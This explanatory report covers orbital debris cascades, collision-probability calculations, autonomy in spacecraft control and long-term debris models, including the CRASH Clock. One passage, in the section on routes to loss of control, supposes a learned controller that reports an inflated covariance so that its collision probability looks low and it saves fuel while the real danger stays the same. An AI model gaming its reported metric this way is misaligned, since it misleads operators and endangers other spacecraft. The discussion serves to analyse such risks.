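# Autonomous spacecraft, loss of control and the risk of an orbital debris cascade

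## Orbits, debris and how spacecraft steer themselves

In an orbital debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments faster than air drag removes them, so the amount of debris grows. NASA scientist Donald Kessler described it in 1978, when there were few satellites and controllers on the ground planned their maneuvers. Many satellites now have some autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out an action without a person approving it at the time. Autonomy helps large fleets avoid collisions, but it also adds to the ways an operator can lose control of a spacecraft. Loss of control means that the operator cannot make the spacecraft do what the operator intends, whatever the cause. The harm that can follow depends a good deal on the spacecraft's orbit.

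### Speed, height and air

Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit (LEO), below about 2,000 km. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. In a circular orbit, its speed is v = √(μ/r), where r is the distance from the Earth's center and μ, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 550 km, this gives a speed of 7.6 km/s and one orbit every 96 minutes. In geostationary orbit (GEO), about 35,800 km up, the speed is 3.1 km/s and one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite stays above one point on the equator.

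Satellites in GEO all travel in the same direction. Old ones drift into orbits tilted by up to 15 degrees, but even those cross the GEO ring at less than 1 km/s. In LEO, orbits tilt at every angle. Two satellites at the same height whose paths cross at an angle θ meet at a speed of 2v sin(θ/2), where v is their orbital speed. For a right angle this is 10.7 km/s, which engineers usually round to 10. At that speed, an aluminum ball 1 cm across carries about 70 kilojoules, as much as a one-tonne car at a little over 40 km/h, and concentrates it on a spot the size of a fingertip.

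Traces of air reach well into LEO. Drag takes energy from a satellite, which sinks into thicker air and then sinks faster. The air at 800 km is more than a hundred times thinner than at 400 km. An object without propulsion comes down from 400 km in roughly months to a year, and from 500 km in a few years. From 800 km it takes roughly a century or more, and from 1,000 km about a thousand years. Light, broad objects fall sooner than compact ones. A more active Sun shortens all these times by heating and expanding the upper atmosphere. In GEO, drag is too weak to bring objects down.

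### Satellites, debris and filed plans

In its *Annual Space Environment Report*, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 44,964 tracked objects in Earth orbit at the end of 2025, with 25,060 of them in LEO and 961 in GEO. Only 16,946 were satellites, working or dead. Most of the others were spent rocket stages, fragments, or the 11,087 objects that nobody has managed to trace to a launch. Rockets added more than 4,000 satellites during 2025. ESA's running online tally (ESA, 2026) listed about 47,360 tracked objects and 15,800 working satellites on 2 November 2026.

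Tracking networks follow objects in LEO down to roughly 10 cm. ESA estimates the number of smaller objects with a statistical model, which gives 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm and 230 million between 1 mm and 1 cm for February 2026. SIDC's *what floats around comes around* explains that specialists often call the pieces of 1 to 10 cm "lethal non-trackable" because they are too small to follow accurately from the ground but large enough to cause catastrophic damage. Operators cannot dodge these pieces, however good their software, and there are about thirty of them for every object in the catalog.

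The effect of drag is clear in figures from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) splits LEO into a lower and an upper part. On 18 November 2026 the lower part held 14,712 working satellites and 33 pieces of cataloged debris. The upper part held 1,493 working satellites and 9,169 pieces of debris, including 2,624 from anti-satellite weapons. (McDowell's totals differ somewhat from ESA's.) Most satellites therefore fly where drag clears debris away, while most tracked fragments orbit higher, where it hardly does. Debris from a collision at 800 km would stay in orbit far longer than debris from the same collision at 450 km.

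Of the 17,247 working satellites in McDowell's count, 11,195 belong to Starlink, the broadband network of the American company SpaceX. More are coming, and in January 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American commercial satellites, raised the number of authorized second-generation Starlinks to 15,000.

In a separate and much larger plan, SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers in orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX proposed altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, in shells up to 50 km thick, and asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC approved the system, now named Starmind, on 25 November, but set deadlines. According to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million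 Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These satellites would be in addition to the 42,000 Starlinks that SpaceX plans, and eight other companies are considering orbital data centers.

The approved satellites are 70 to 75 m in size and will fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Drag clears debris from the bottom of that range in years, but debris at the top stays for about a millennium. The approval carries conditions, and the first satellites are to fly just below existing Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). Nobody knows whether SpaceX will build anything near the full million satellites, which would be more than sixty times the number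 working today.

Many of these satellites would follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is continuous. Smith describes two versions of this orbit, one crossing the equator northward at dawn and the other at dusk. If an operator used both versions at the same altitude, satellites in one would meet those in the other almost head-on, at a relative speed of about 15 km/s.

### From tracking to burn

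Two satellites closing at 10 km/s are still 1,000 km apart 100 seconds before they meet. An onboard camera would detect the other object too late to help much. Operators therefore rely on forecasts, usually made days ahead, to avoid collisions.

To track objects in orbit, radars and telescopes repeatedly measure their positions, and many working satellites add readings from their own GPS receivers. Software fits an orbit to these measurements and projects it forward in time. An operator's forecast for its own satellite is called an ephemeris, and a good one includes planned maneuvers. The forecast comes with a covariance, which is the stated uncertainty of the predicted position. This uncertainty covers a roughly cigar-shaped region around the predicted point, stretched along the direction of travel and growing with each hour of the forecast.

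Next, software compares the forecasts pair by pair and looks for conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches. For each conjunction it works out the probability of collision (Pc), the estimated chance that the approach ends in impact, given the uncertainty in both orbits. The encounter lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so the two paths are practically straight lines, and only the sideways miss distance matters. Let d be the predicted miss, R the radii of the two objects added together and σ the combined uncertainty, taken for simplicity as equal in every sideways direction. When R is small compared with σ,

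Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

This is the area of a disk of radius R multiplied by the density of the cloud of possible positions at the disk. If R is 10 m, the predicted miss is 200 m and the uncertainty is 100 m, Pc is about 7 in 10,000. If better tracking cuts the uncertainty to 30 m and the predicted miss stays at 200 m, Pc correctly drops to practically zero. But Pc also drops if the tracking gets worse. With an uncertainty of 1 km it is only 5 in 100,000, because the cloud is spread so thinly that little of it lies on the disk. Engineers call this dilution, and it means that a low Pc can result from either a safe pass or poor tracking. Pc also grows with the square of R, so treating a 70-meter Starmind satellite as a sphere of 35 m radius would raise the 7 in 10,000 about twelvefold.

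An operator or a program then decides whether to move the satellite. Many operators act when the probability of collision passes about 1 in 10,000, and Starlink acts at much lower values. ESA counts conjunctions from 1 in a million upward, where an operator may begin to watch more closely without moving the satellite. If the other object is debris, only one side can move, so the choice is fairly simple. If both objects are working satellites, their operators need to coordinate, because they can create a new conjunction if each moves without telling the other. In ESA's yearly statistics since 2015, conjunctions between working satellites have increased in the lower part of LEO, while most conjunctions higher up still involve debris.

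The burn itself is tiny, and the satellite usually makes it along its direction of travel. Speeding up by Δv lifts the orbit slightly. The higher orbit is longer and slower, and the time for one lap grows by a fraction 3Δv/v. On each lap the satellite thus arrives late, and it falls behind its old schedule by a distance of about

3 × Δv × t

after a time t. For a burn of 1 cm/s and a day of 86,400 seconds the result is 2,592 m, or roughly 2.6 km. The height, meanwhile, changes by less than 40 m. An hour's notice would buy only a hundred meters or so for the same burn, which is why operators like to decide early.

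By the same arithmetic, small errors in speed become large errors in position. An error of 1 mm/s in a measured speed puts the forecast off by 260 m a day later. A satellite that makes an unannounced burn of 1 cm/s will be 2.6 km from its expected position the next day. The last step therefore matters as much as the burn. Before firing the thrusters, the operator checks the planned path against the catalog for new conjunctions. Afterwards it measures the orbit again and sends out a new ephemeris, and the cycle starts over.

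### Degrees of autonomy

Under plain ground command, a controller writes each instruction and sends it while the satellite passes over an antenna. A pass in LEO lasts about ten minutes. Even under this arrangement, most spacecraft have an automatic safe mode, in which software responds to a fault by switching off nonessential equipment and turning the solar panels toward the Sun.

Preauthorized rules go further by letting software act without asking for approval. People decide in advance, for example, that the satellite will make a certain burn if Pc exceeds a certain value. An engineer can still read such a rule and work out what it will do with any input. Behavior is harder to predict with onboard planning, where people set a goal and some limits and a program searches for actions to reach the goal. In 1999, NASA tested this with Remote Agent, planning software that ran the Deep Space 1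 probe for parts of several days.

In learned control, engineers train a neural network to turn sensor readings into thruster commands instead of writing the rule themselves. They train it mostly in simulation, scoring what it does and adjusting it until it scores well. They can test the network as often as they like, but they cannot read the rule from its millions of numbers, so they can only partly predict how it will behave in situations unlike its training.

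One spacecraft can mix all of these. A servicing vehicle might use a trained network to recognize its target, a planner to choose the approach and a fixed rule to back away, with a person on the ground holding a veto. It therefore makes more sense to assess the autonomy of each function than of the spacecraft as a whole.

### Four routes to loss of control

The simplest way to lose control of a satellite is for it to stop working. Cosmos 2251, a Russian communications satellite long out of service, could not maneuver when it collided with the working satellite Iridium 33 almost 800 km up on 10 February 2009. Both were destroyed. Jonathan's Space Pages lists more than 3,000 dead satellites still in orbit. Another 2,298 work but have no means of maneuvering, so their operators cannot move them out of the way even though they have not lost control of them.

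After a software or sensor fault, a spacecraft keeps operating but acts on wrong information. The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi broke up in 2016 after its control system registered a rotation that was not happening. The system's attempts to correct this rotation made the telescope spin until parts of it tore off. ESA classifies the breakup as one caused by a design flaw.

In a hijacking, a spacecraft carries out commands from someone other than its operator. In 2023, ESA let a team from the French company Thales try this on OPS-SAT, a small satellite built for experiments. The team got into the onboard system and altered the pictures from the camera. A hostile group with the same kind of access to a satellite with thrusters could fire them.

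Misaligned behavior occurs when software works as built but pursues something other than what its operators intended. Suppose, for example, that engineers train a controller to save fuel while keeping the reported Pc below 1 in 10,000, and that the controller also sets the covariance used in the calculation. Faced with the 200-meter miss, it can burn fuel to maneuver, or it can report an uncertainty of 1 km instead of 100 m, which lowers Pc from 7 in 10,000 to 5 in 100,000. The second option scores better because it saves fuel, but it leaves the actual danger unchanged, even though there has been no malfunction or intrusion.

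These routes affect other spacecraft differently. A dead satellite follows a path that other operators can forecast and avoid, though at 800 km they may have to keep avoiding it for a century. A faulty, hijacked or misaligned satellite may still have working thrusters, and then each small burn makes the forecasts used to avoid it less accurate. Fleets of identical satellites could also suffer a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a bad update or a stolen key, disables many spacecraft together.

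Trackers on the ground cannot easily tell the routes apart because they see only motion. ESA cautions that even in ordinary operations, a maneuver to avoid a collision can look much like one that keeps a satellite on its normal track.

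## Long-term models of collision cascades

A spacecraft that its operator can no longer control becomes one more object for other operators to avoid. Its long-term harm depends on how often orbiting objects collide and how long the fragments stay in orbit. Researchers have modeled both since the 1970s, usually projecting one or two centuries ahead.

### The square law

In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978) took a process that astronomers had proposed for the growth of the asteroid belt and applied it to satellites. When two satellites collide, each fragment raises the chance of further collisions, and in time a belt of debris builds up around the Earth. Kessler and Cour-Palais concluded that this belt could become a greater hazard to spacecraft than natural meteoroids.

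The calculation is like one for molecules in a gas. A satellite with collision area σ, moving at speed v relative to its neighbors, sweeps through a volume σv every second. If N objects share a volume V, there are N/V of them in each unit of volume, and the satellite meets on average σvN/V of them per second. Adding this up for all N objects, and halving it so that each pair counts only once, gives a collision rate of

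N²σv / 2V.

Doubling the number of objects in orbit quadruples the rate of collisions. It only doubles the rate at which old fuel tanks and batteries explode, because each object explodes independently of the others.

Kessler (2009), in *The Kessler Syndrome*, compared the forecast with three decades of records. The 1978 paper used a catalog of 3,866 objects, for which the expected rate was 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year, or about one every 77 years. By 2009 the catalog held about 13,000 objects, and the expected rate had risen to about one every eight years. The 1978 paper implied two catastrophic collisions by 2009 for growth close to what occurred. Trackers had recorded four collisions between cataloged objects since 1991, but only the one between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 was catastrophic. Kessler thought the numbers were too small to have much statistical significance. He also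 pointed out that a fragment hitting an antenna or a solar panel may leave the rest of the satellite intact.

For the almost 45,000 objects that ESA counted at the end of 2025, the same rule would give nearly two catastrophic collisions a year. The actual rate has been far lower. Some of the growth in the catalog comes from better tracking. Much of the rest consists of working satellites that fly low and steer to avoid collisions, and the square law alone does not account for that steering.

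### A source-and-sink equation

The simplest equation for a cascade has two sources, launches and collisions, and one sink, drag:

dN/dt = L + kFN² − N/T.

N is the number of objects and L the number that operators launch each year. The constant k sets how often objects collide, F is the number of fragments from each collision, and T is the average time in years before drag removes an object. Suppose launches stop, so that L is zero. New fragments then exactly replace the losses when kFN² equals N/T, which happens at

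N = 1/(kFT).

The population grows above this threshold, even without new launches, and shrinks below it. The threshold is inversely proportional to the debris lifetime T, so it falls a hundredfold when T rises from 1 year to 100.

The 1978 figures give a k of about one in a billion (0.013 divided by the square of 3,866). The table uses this value and 100 fragments per collision, a count that includes only those heavy enough to destroy another satellite.

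| Debris lifetime T | Rough altitude | Threshold without launches | Time to double, starting from twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 km | 10 million objects | 5 months |
| 100 years | 800 km | 100,000 objects | 40 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 km | 10,000 objects | 400 years |

These numbers are illustrative, since k depends on how objects are distributed. The last column shows that a cascade develops most slowly in the high orbits, where it takes the fewest objects to start. At twice the threshold, collisions add fragments twice as fast as drag removes objects, so the population grows by N/T a year. For a lifetime of 100 years, that is 1% a year at first.

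Launches make the condition stricter. The population can then settle at a steady level only if L is below 1/(4kFT²). With the values in the table, the limit is 2.5 million objects a year for a lifetime of 1 year and 250 a year for a lifetime of 100 years.

The lifetime T is increasing. Greenhouse gases warm the air near the ground but cool the upper atmosphere, which contracts. The air where satellites fly becomes thinner and slows debris less. Parker, Brown and Linares (2025) simulated this effect and found that the satellite capacity of the most popular regions could fall by 50 to 66% by 2100, MIT News reported. Capacity means the number of standard satellites that an altitude range can hold without unstable growth in debris. The estimate is for altitudes of 200 to 1,000 km and a fall measured from the year 2000, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). In the simple equation, a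 50 to 66% fall corresponds to debris staying up two to three times as long.

The equation oversimplifies by treating fragments and working satellites as the same kind of object, and all of LEO as one well-mixed box. Research models distinguish between types of object and between altitudes. *A Dynamical Systems Analysis of the Effects of the Launch Rate Distribution* (2022), for example, uses an MIT model that divides LEO into shells by altitude and counts three kinds of object in each.

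### Simulating two centuries

Full simulations track individual objects, starting from a real catalog of their masses, sizes and orbits. The program moves the objects forward in small time steps, lowering their orbits to account for drag. At each step it estimates the chance that an object explodes or that two objects collide, and draws a random number to decide whether the event happens. If it does, the program adds fragments to the population using a breakup model based on ground tests and real breakups. Chance strongly affects each run, so researchers repeat each scenario dozens of times and average the results.

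The effect of a collision depends heavily on whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it destroys the target completely. The usual threshold is an impact energy of 40 joules per gram of the target's mass. At 10 km/s, a fragment with 1/1,250 of the target's mass reaches this threshold, so a 560-gram fragment can shatter a 700 kg satellite.

In *Earth Satellite Population Instability*, Liou and Johnson of NASA examined what would happen if launches stopped. They ran 50 simulations of 200 years each with the agency's LEGEND model, assuming no launches after December 2004 and no disposal maneuvers. Until about 2055, new collision fragments roughly replaced the objects that drag removed. After that the population grew. The runs averaged 18.2 collisions, of which 10.8 were catastrophic, which is one catastrophic collision every 18 or 19 years. About 60% of the catastrophic collisions took place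 at altitudes between 900 and 1,000 km. The number of objects there more than tripled and the collision probability rose tenfold, as expected from the square law.

Liou and Johnson concluded that only removing large objects from orbit could prevent this growth, and they found no removal method that was both feasible and affordable at the time. Their starting population predates the Chinese anti-satellite test of 2007 and the Iridium collision of 2009, both of which left thousands of fragments at high altitude.

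ESA publishes similar simulations every year. For the 2026 edition, its analysts ran two scenarios 100 times each over 200 years, starting from the January 2025 population. The first scenario assumes that launches stop and explosions die out within 18 years, but debris in LEO is still likely to increase. The second assumes that launches continue much as they did from 2017 to 2025 and that operators deploy and replenish constellations according to public plans. In this scenario, the collision rate grows exponentially.

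ESA measures the danger with an index that multiplies each object's chance of a catastrophic collision by the harm its fragments would do to working satellites, then adds up the results. After two centuries of continued launches, the total would be four times ESA's first target for a sustainable environment. That target is the index that would result from 2014 launch traffic if 90% of disposals within 25 years succeeded. Inactive objects account for 96% of today's index, and spent rocket stages alone for 65%. The risk is concentrated around an altitude of 850 km.

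Nobody can predict two centuries of launches, so the scenario with future launches is more useful for comparing policies than as a forecast. The no-launch scenario doesn't require such a prediction. Its results still depend on the breakup model and on assumptions about the atmosphere, but NASA and ESA both found that debris would increase, even though they used different simulation programs and starting dates.

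### The critical number at each altitude

In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025), Lewis and Kessler used a method more detailed than the simple equation but less detailed than a full simulation. They calculated how many intact objects (satellites and rocket stages) an altitude range can hold before each breakup causes, on average, at least one more. That average is like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A destroyed satellite produces a certain number of fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass, and each fragment has some chance of hitting a satellite as it sinks, before drag removes it. If the fragments from one breakup cause fewer than one further breakup on average, the chain dies out.

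The critical number is therefore proportional to air density, and it falls as the fragments become more numerous or the satellites larger. Lewis and Kessler estimated the number of dangerous fragments per satellite from breakups in orbit and in ground tests. The median was 112. The lowest estimate was 25, for Iridium 33, which may not have taken the full force of its collision, and the highest was 145, for a test satellite in a laboratory. They had no comparable data for rocket stages and considered this gap the model's largest uncertainty.

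They calculated two thresholds. Above the "unstable" threshold, the number of fragments rises until it settles at a new, higher level. Above the "runaway" threshold, it rises without limit, though over an infinite time. Below 1,020 km, the upper limit of the new calculation, the February 1999 catalog exceeded the runaway threshold only between about 800 and 1,000 km. It also exceeded that threshold from 1,300 to 1,420 km. The March 2025 catalog exceeded the unstable threshold everywhere from 420 to 1,000 km. It was at or above the runaway threshold from 520 to 620 km and far above it from 620 to 1,000 km. The thresholds had changed little since the original calculation in 2001, so the difference came from the satellites launched between the two catalogs.

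The calculation's one large weakness is that it treats every object as unable to maneuver, although Starlink satellites, which do maneuver, made up a large part of the 2025 catalog. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) acknowledged that the earlier result was probably too pessimistic for this reason, and added maneuvers to the model.

### Where avoidance and disposal enter

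All these models represent autonomy only as a few percentages. ESA assumed that constellation satellites with propulsion avoid collisions for as long as they work. Its default success rates for disposal at the end of a mission were 90% for constellations, 70% for rocket stages and 15% for other satellites. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) note in *An Orbital House of Cards* that many simulations assume that working satellites avoid collisions perfectly. Such a model could represent a software fault, a hijacking or misaligned behavior only as a lower success rate. An average rate also poorly describes a common-cause failure, which would disable many satellites at once.

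The equation that Lewis uses makes the effect of these rates fairly easy to see. Let ε be the share of avoidance maneuvers that succeed, and α the fraction of the collision risk that remains even when they do. A working satellite then keeps a fraction

εα + (1 − ε)

of the risk it would have if it never maneuvered. Lewis set α at 1% and ε at 100%, so 1% of the risk remains. If one maneuver in a hundred fails, the remaining risk doubles to 2%. If one in ten fails, it is about 11%.

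Dead satellites keep their full collision risk, and they accumulate in orbit. Lewis assumed a working life of five years and a failure rate of 1%, so 20 satellites in a fleet of 10,000 would fail each year. If drag takes 100 years to bring them down, the fleet eventually has 2,000 dead satellites. The 10,000 working satellites, each with 1% of the risk of a dead one, together add only as much risk as 100 dead ones. If drag takes five years, there are only 100 dead satellites, and the two groups add equal risk.

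If avoidance success drops from 100% to 90%, the fleet's total exposure rises about sixfold at 500 km but only by about half at 800 km. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, exposure triples at 500 km and grows almost fivefold at 800 km. An operator at 800 km would therefore gain more from satellites that reliably come down than from better avoidance software, though the software matters a great deal at 500 km.

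Lewis applied the full model to 16 constellations, each on its own in an otherwise empty LEO. Nine exceeded a threshold under at least some plausible assumptions about their satellites, and six of those exceeded the runaway threshold. Starmind was one of the six, whether its satellites had the dimensions of a current Starlink satellite or the much larger ones that SpaceX has stated. Fleet size was a poor guide to the outcome. A planned network of 15,000 Starlink satellites for mobile phones stayed below both thresholds, while 528 satellites planned by the European operator Eutelsat exceeded the unstable threshold.

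The clearest test of lost maneuverability used E-Space's plan for some 454,000 very small satellites. With working collision avoidance, the constellation stayed below both thresholds. When Lewis assumed that the satellites had no propulsion, the constellation exceeded the runaway threshold at every altitude above 360 km, and the highest planned orbit could hold fewer than 100 satellites.

The critical sizes were also consistently larger when satellites kept steering until they reached the atmosphere. US rules allow an operator to leave a satellite in an orbit from which it will fall within five years. Operators who do this normally drain its fuel and batteries first to prevent an explosion, after which it can no longer steer away from other objects.

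A modest change in assumptions could alter some results for constellations close to a threshold. For instance, Eutelsat's existing and planned fleets together are above the runaway threshold if satellites work for five years, but below it if they work for eight. The larger simplifications mostly make the results optimistic. Lewis left out all existing debris and every other constellation, and assumed that operators avoid collisions better than they actually do.

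Even perfect software would leave some risk. Some fragments are too small to track, and Lewis and Kessler point out that new ones take time to enter the public catalog after a breakup. A large fleet also does not act on many risks because each is below its threshold for action, and together these can be substantial.

### Whether a cascade has begun

Kessler wrote that he never meant the cascade to take place over days or months, though popular accounts often describe the Kessler syndrome as a sudden chain reaction that makes an orbit unusable within hours or days. Thiele and colleagues describe its early phase as slow growth that takes decades to centuries to develop. Their CRASH Clock, which is measured in days, gives the time to a first possible collision if all maneuvering stopped, not the speed of a cascade. Kessler did warn that large constellations, giant structures or anti-satellite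 warfare could create conditions in which one failure leads to many others in much less than a year, but he gave no calculation for this.

The process is slow enough that it could already be under way with little noticeable change from year to year. Kessler thought in 2009 that the environment had passed the critical threshold. The no-launch simulations support him, because the threshold is by definition the level above which debris increases even without launches. The evidence is strongest between about 800 and 1,000 km, where dead satellites and rocket stages, which cannot maneuver, cause most of the risk. It is weaker between 520 and 620 km, where the runaway result depends on treating thousands of working satellites as if they were dead.

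Others think operators and governments can still control the danger. McKnight (2024) takes this view in *Enabling Enduring Space Safety by Managing Orbital Debris*, written for LeoLabs, an American company that tracks satellites by radar. There is a reasonable case for this view. According to ESA, explosions and other breakups without a collision still produce most new debris, and better design and disposal can prevent many of them. Much of the long-term risk comes from old rocket stages, which are large and easy to track, so removing some of them could reduce the risk considerably. Because the debris grows over decades, there is also time to do this.

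Disposal could also slow the growth. *Understanding long term OD population dynamics* cites a 2013 study by the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of national space agencies. The study suggested that the trackable population in LEO might grow only linearly if operators brought down 90% of their objects within 25 years, but it assumed the launch rates of the time. ESA now considers 90% insufficient to reduce the amount of debris and wants success rates close to 100%. Actual rates are often lower. Among satellites heavier than a tonne whose missions have ended since 2020, only 57% are in orbits that will take them out of LEO within 25 years.

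Even a full cascade would not necessarily confine people to Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* says an accidental cascade is plausible if launches increase greatly, but argues that debris would not stop rockets from passing through LEO. A rocket bound for a higher orbit crosses the dangerous region in minutes, whereas a satellite has to survive there for years.

On 1 January 2026 Michael Nicolls, the head of Starlink engineering, announced that SpaceX would reduce the risk by lowering about 4,400 satellites from around 550 km to around 480 km during the year. The Sun is approaching the quiet part of its cycle, so dead satellites will stay up longer. Nicolls expected the move to shorten the time a dead satellite stays in orbit from more than four years to a few months, a reduction of over 80%. In the source-and-sink equation this raises the threshold at least fivefold, although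 crowding the satellites into a narrower band raises k and offsets part of this gain.

In Lewis and Kessler's model, the benefit of the move depends on the altitude considered. They compare each threshold with the number of objects between a given altitude and 1,020 km. The move takes 4,400 satellites out of the count at 520 km, where the runaway region began in 2025, but leaves the count at 450 km unchanged. They also caution that low orbits can still become unstable, because operators keep replacing the satellites there for decades. SpaceX also plans to fly some of its Starmind satellites about twice as high, at up to 1,002 km.

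## Estimates of what follows when many satellites lose control at once

A common-cause failure could stop thousands of satellites from avoiding collisions on the same day. Long-term simulations represent such failures poorly. In December 2025 Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) to measure how long operators would have to restore control. It is the expected time to a possible catastrophic collision in low Earth orbit if all maneuvering stopped. By May 2026 it had fallen to 2.5 days.

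### How the clock works

The calculation applies the square law of Kessler and Cour-Palais to each altitude separately. Thiele and colleagues divide LEO into shells 1 km thick and use the public catalog to count the satellites, rocket stages and debris in each. For satellites in a shell of volume V, the rate of possible collisions is

½ × n² × A × v × V.

Here n is the number of satellites per unit volume, v is the average speed at which two of them meet, and A is the area around one satellite that another must pass through to count as a possible collision. For two different kinds of object, the product of their densities replaces n² and there is no factor of one half. The total rate is the sum over all shells and all kinds of pair, and the clock is one divided by that total.

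The area A is π times the square of an assumed miss distance. This distance is 10 m if both objects are satellites or rocket stages, 5 m if one is debris, and 10 cm if both are debris. The areas are roughly 300, 79 and 0.03 square meters. For randomly tilted orbits, the average relative speed is four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km/s.

The paper works through a shell 30 km thick at 550 km, the most crowded part of LEO in June 2025. It has a volume of about 18 billion cubic kilometers and a density of 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometer, which makes about 3,600 satellites. At 10 km/s, an area of 300 square meters sweeps through about 260 cubic kilometers a day. One satellite therefore has a chance of about 5 in 100,000 a day of passing within 10 m of another, and would wait some 50 years for it to happen. With 3,600 satellites, and each pair counted once, the shell as a whole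 has about 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days. (The paper's rate per second omits the half, so it is twice what the daily rate implies.)

The formula assumes that satellites are scattered at random within each shell, whereas real constellations follow a regular pattern. To see whether this matters, the team also simulated the cataloged objects moving along their actual orbits. For June 2025, the simulation produced an approach within 1 km every 44 seconds in LEO. The formula in the paper's first version gave 20 seconds, or about 40 if each pair counts only once. Approaches within 100 m occurred every 56 minutes in the simulation. Approaches within 10 m should occur about every four days, a hundred times less often, because the area is a hundred times smaller.

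This agreement supports the formula for near misses, though the step from 100 m to 10 m relies on scaling. The simulation left out air drag, and the 100 m result comes from a single starting date. In that run, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 m of each other in the first three hours, so a first collision could come much sooner than the average.

### Values and revisions

The chance of at least one possible collision during an outage of length t is

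1 − exp(−t / clock).

With a clock of 2.5 days, this is 33% for an outage of one day and 18% for one of twelve hours. The table's clock values up to March 2026 come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, a page that the team keeps at the University of British Columbia. The May 2026 value comes from an article by the team that the South African site Stuff republished.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision in 24 hours |
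|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| January 2025 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These odds apply to LEO as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* gave the 17% as the average satellite's daily risk, which overstates that risk several thousandfold.

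The first version of the paper gave a clock of 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025, and many news reports still use those numbers. Its formula counted each pair of satellites twice, which gave 0.19 possible collisions a day in the 550 km shell instead of 0.09. Aaron Boley, a co-author, told Live Science in *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* that the team had come to think its clock was slightly too short. The revised paper gives 164 days for 2018 and 5.5 days for June 2025. The clock has since dropped below 2.8 days because the orbits have become more crowded.

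Launches alone do not easily explain the latest drop. At about 100 satellites a week, they added roughly a tenth to the population between late January and May 2026. That would raise the collision rate by a little over a fifth, but the rate rose by half. Tighter packing probably accounts for much of the difference, since SpaceX was lowering thousands of Starlinks into a narrower band around 480 km during the year. If so, the move has left operators less time to recover from an outage, although it also brings dead satellites down sooner.

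### How close counts as a collision

Two satellites whose centers pass 10 m apart may miss or may clip each other's solar panels. Thiele and colleagues therefore also calculate a stricter version of the clock, with miss distances of 4.8 m between satellites and 2.4 m between a satellite and debris. For June 2025, it gives 23 days instead of 5.5. Both versions use the same orbits, but the collision area shrinks with the square of the miss distance. Reducing that distance from 10 m to 4.8 m makes the area 4.3 times smaller, which accounts for almost the entire difference. On the stricter clock, the chance of a collision within a day in June 2025 was 4% rather than 17%. Applying the same ratio to the May 2026 value of 2.5 days would give about 10 days.

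An earlier version of the Outer Space Institute page defined the clock as the expected time to a collision. The current version uses "potential collision" instead, which fits the 10 m distance better.

Another calculation supports the shorter values. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, modeled an explosion whose radiation disables satellites. They based the collision areas on the dimensions of each class of object and each generation of Starlink. They calculated that if every satellite in the catalog of 14 January 2026 could no longer maneuver, the clock would be about 4 days, close to the table's 3.8 days for that month. The two results are not fully independent, because Thiele worked on both studies and the later one adapts the earlier method.

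Aaron Rosengren, who teaches aerospace engineering at UC San Diego and took no part in the study, told Scientific American that the exact number matters less than the trend. That seems right, since changing the miss distance can alter the clock's value fourfold, while the value has fallen more than sixtyfold since 2018. The clock also leaves out objects too small to track, so its value is somewhat too long.

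### Whether everything would fail together

The team describes the clock as a worst case and names three events that could cause widespread loss of control, which are an exceptionally strong solar storm, a bad software update and a cyberattack. It does not estimate how likely any of them is. The risk depends heavily on how many satellites fail, because a working satellite can still dodge a dead one. If a tenth of the satellites in the 550 km shell fail and the rest keep avoiding them, only one pair in a hundred consists of two failed satellites. The expected time to a possible collision between two failed satellites then rises from 11 days to about three years.

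**Solar storms.** The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in decades, and the extra drag pulled satellites down. Thiele and colleagues note that more than half of all satellites maneuvered within three days, first to make up for the drag and then to avoid collisions that so many maneuvers had made possible. Their thrusters evidently worked, but their positions were hard to forecast, since the uncertainty in a satellite's position can reach several kilometers in such conditions.

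With a position uncertainty of 3 km and a combined radius of 10 m for the two objects, even a forecast of a direct hit gives a collision probability of only about 6 in a million. An operator who maneuvers only when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000 would therefore never maneuver. Starlink's threshold is 1 in 30 million, and at that level a satellite would have to dodge nearly everything predicted to pass within 10 km. In the simulated orbits of June 2025, approaches that close would occur about twice a second across LEO.

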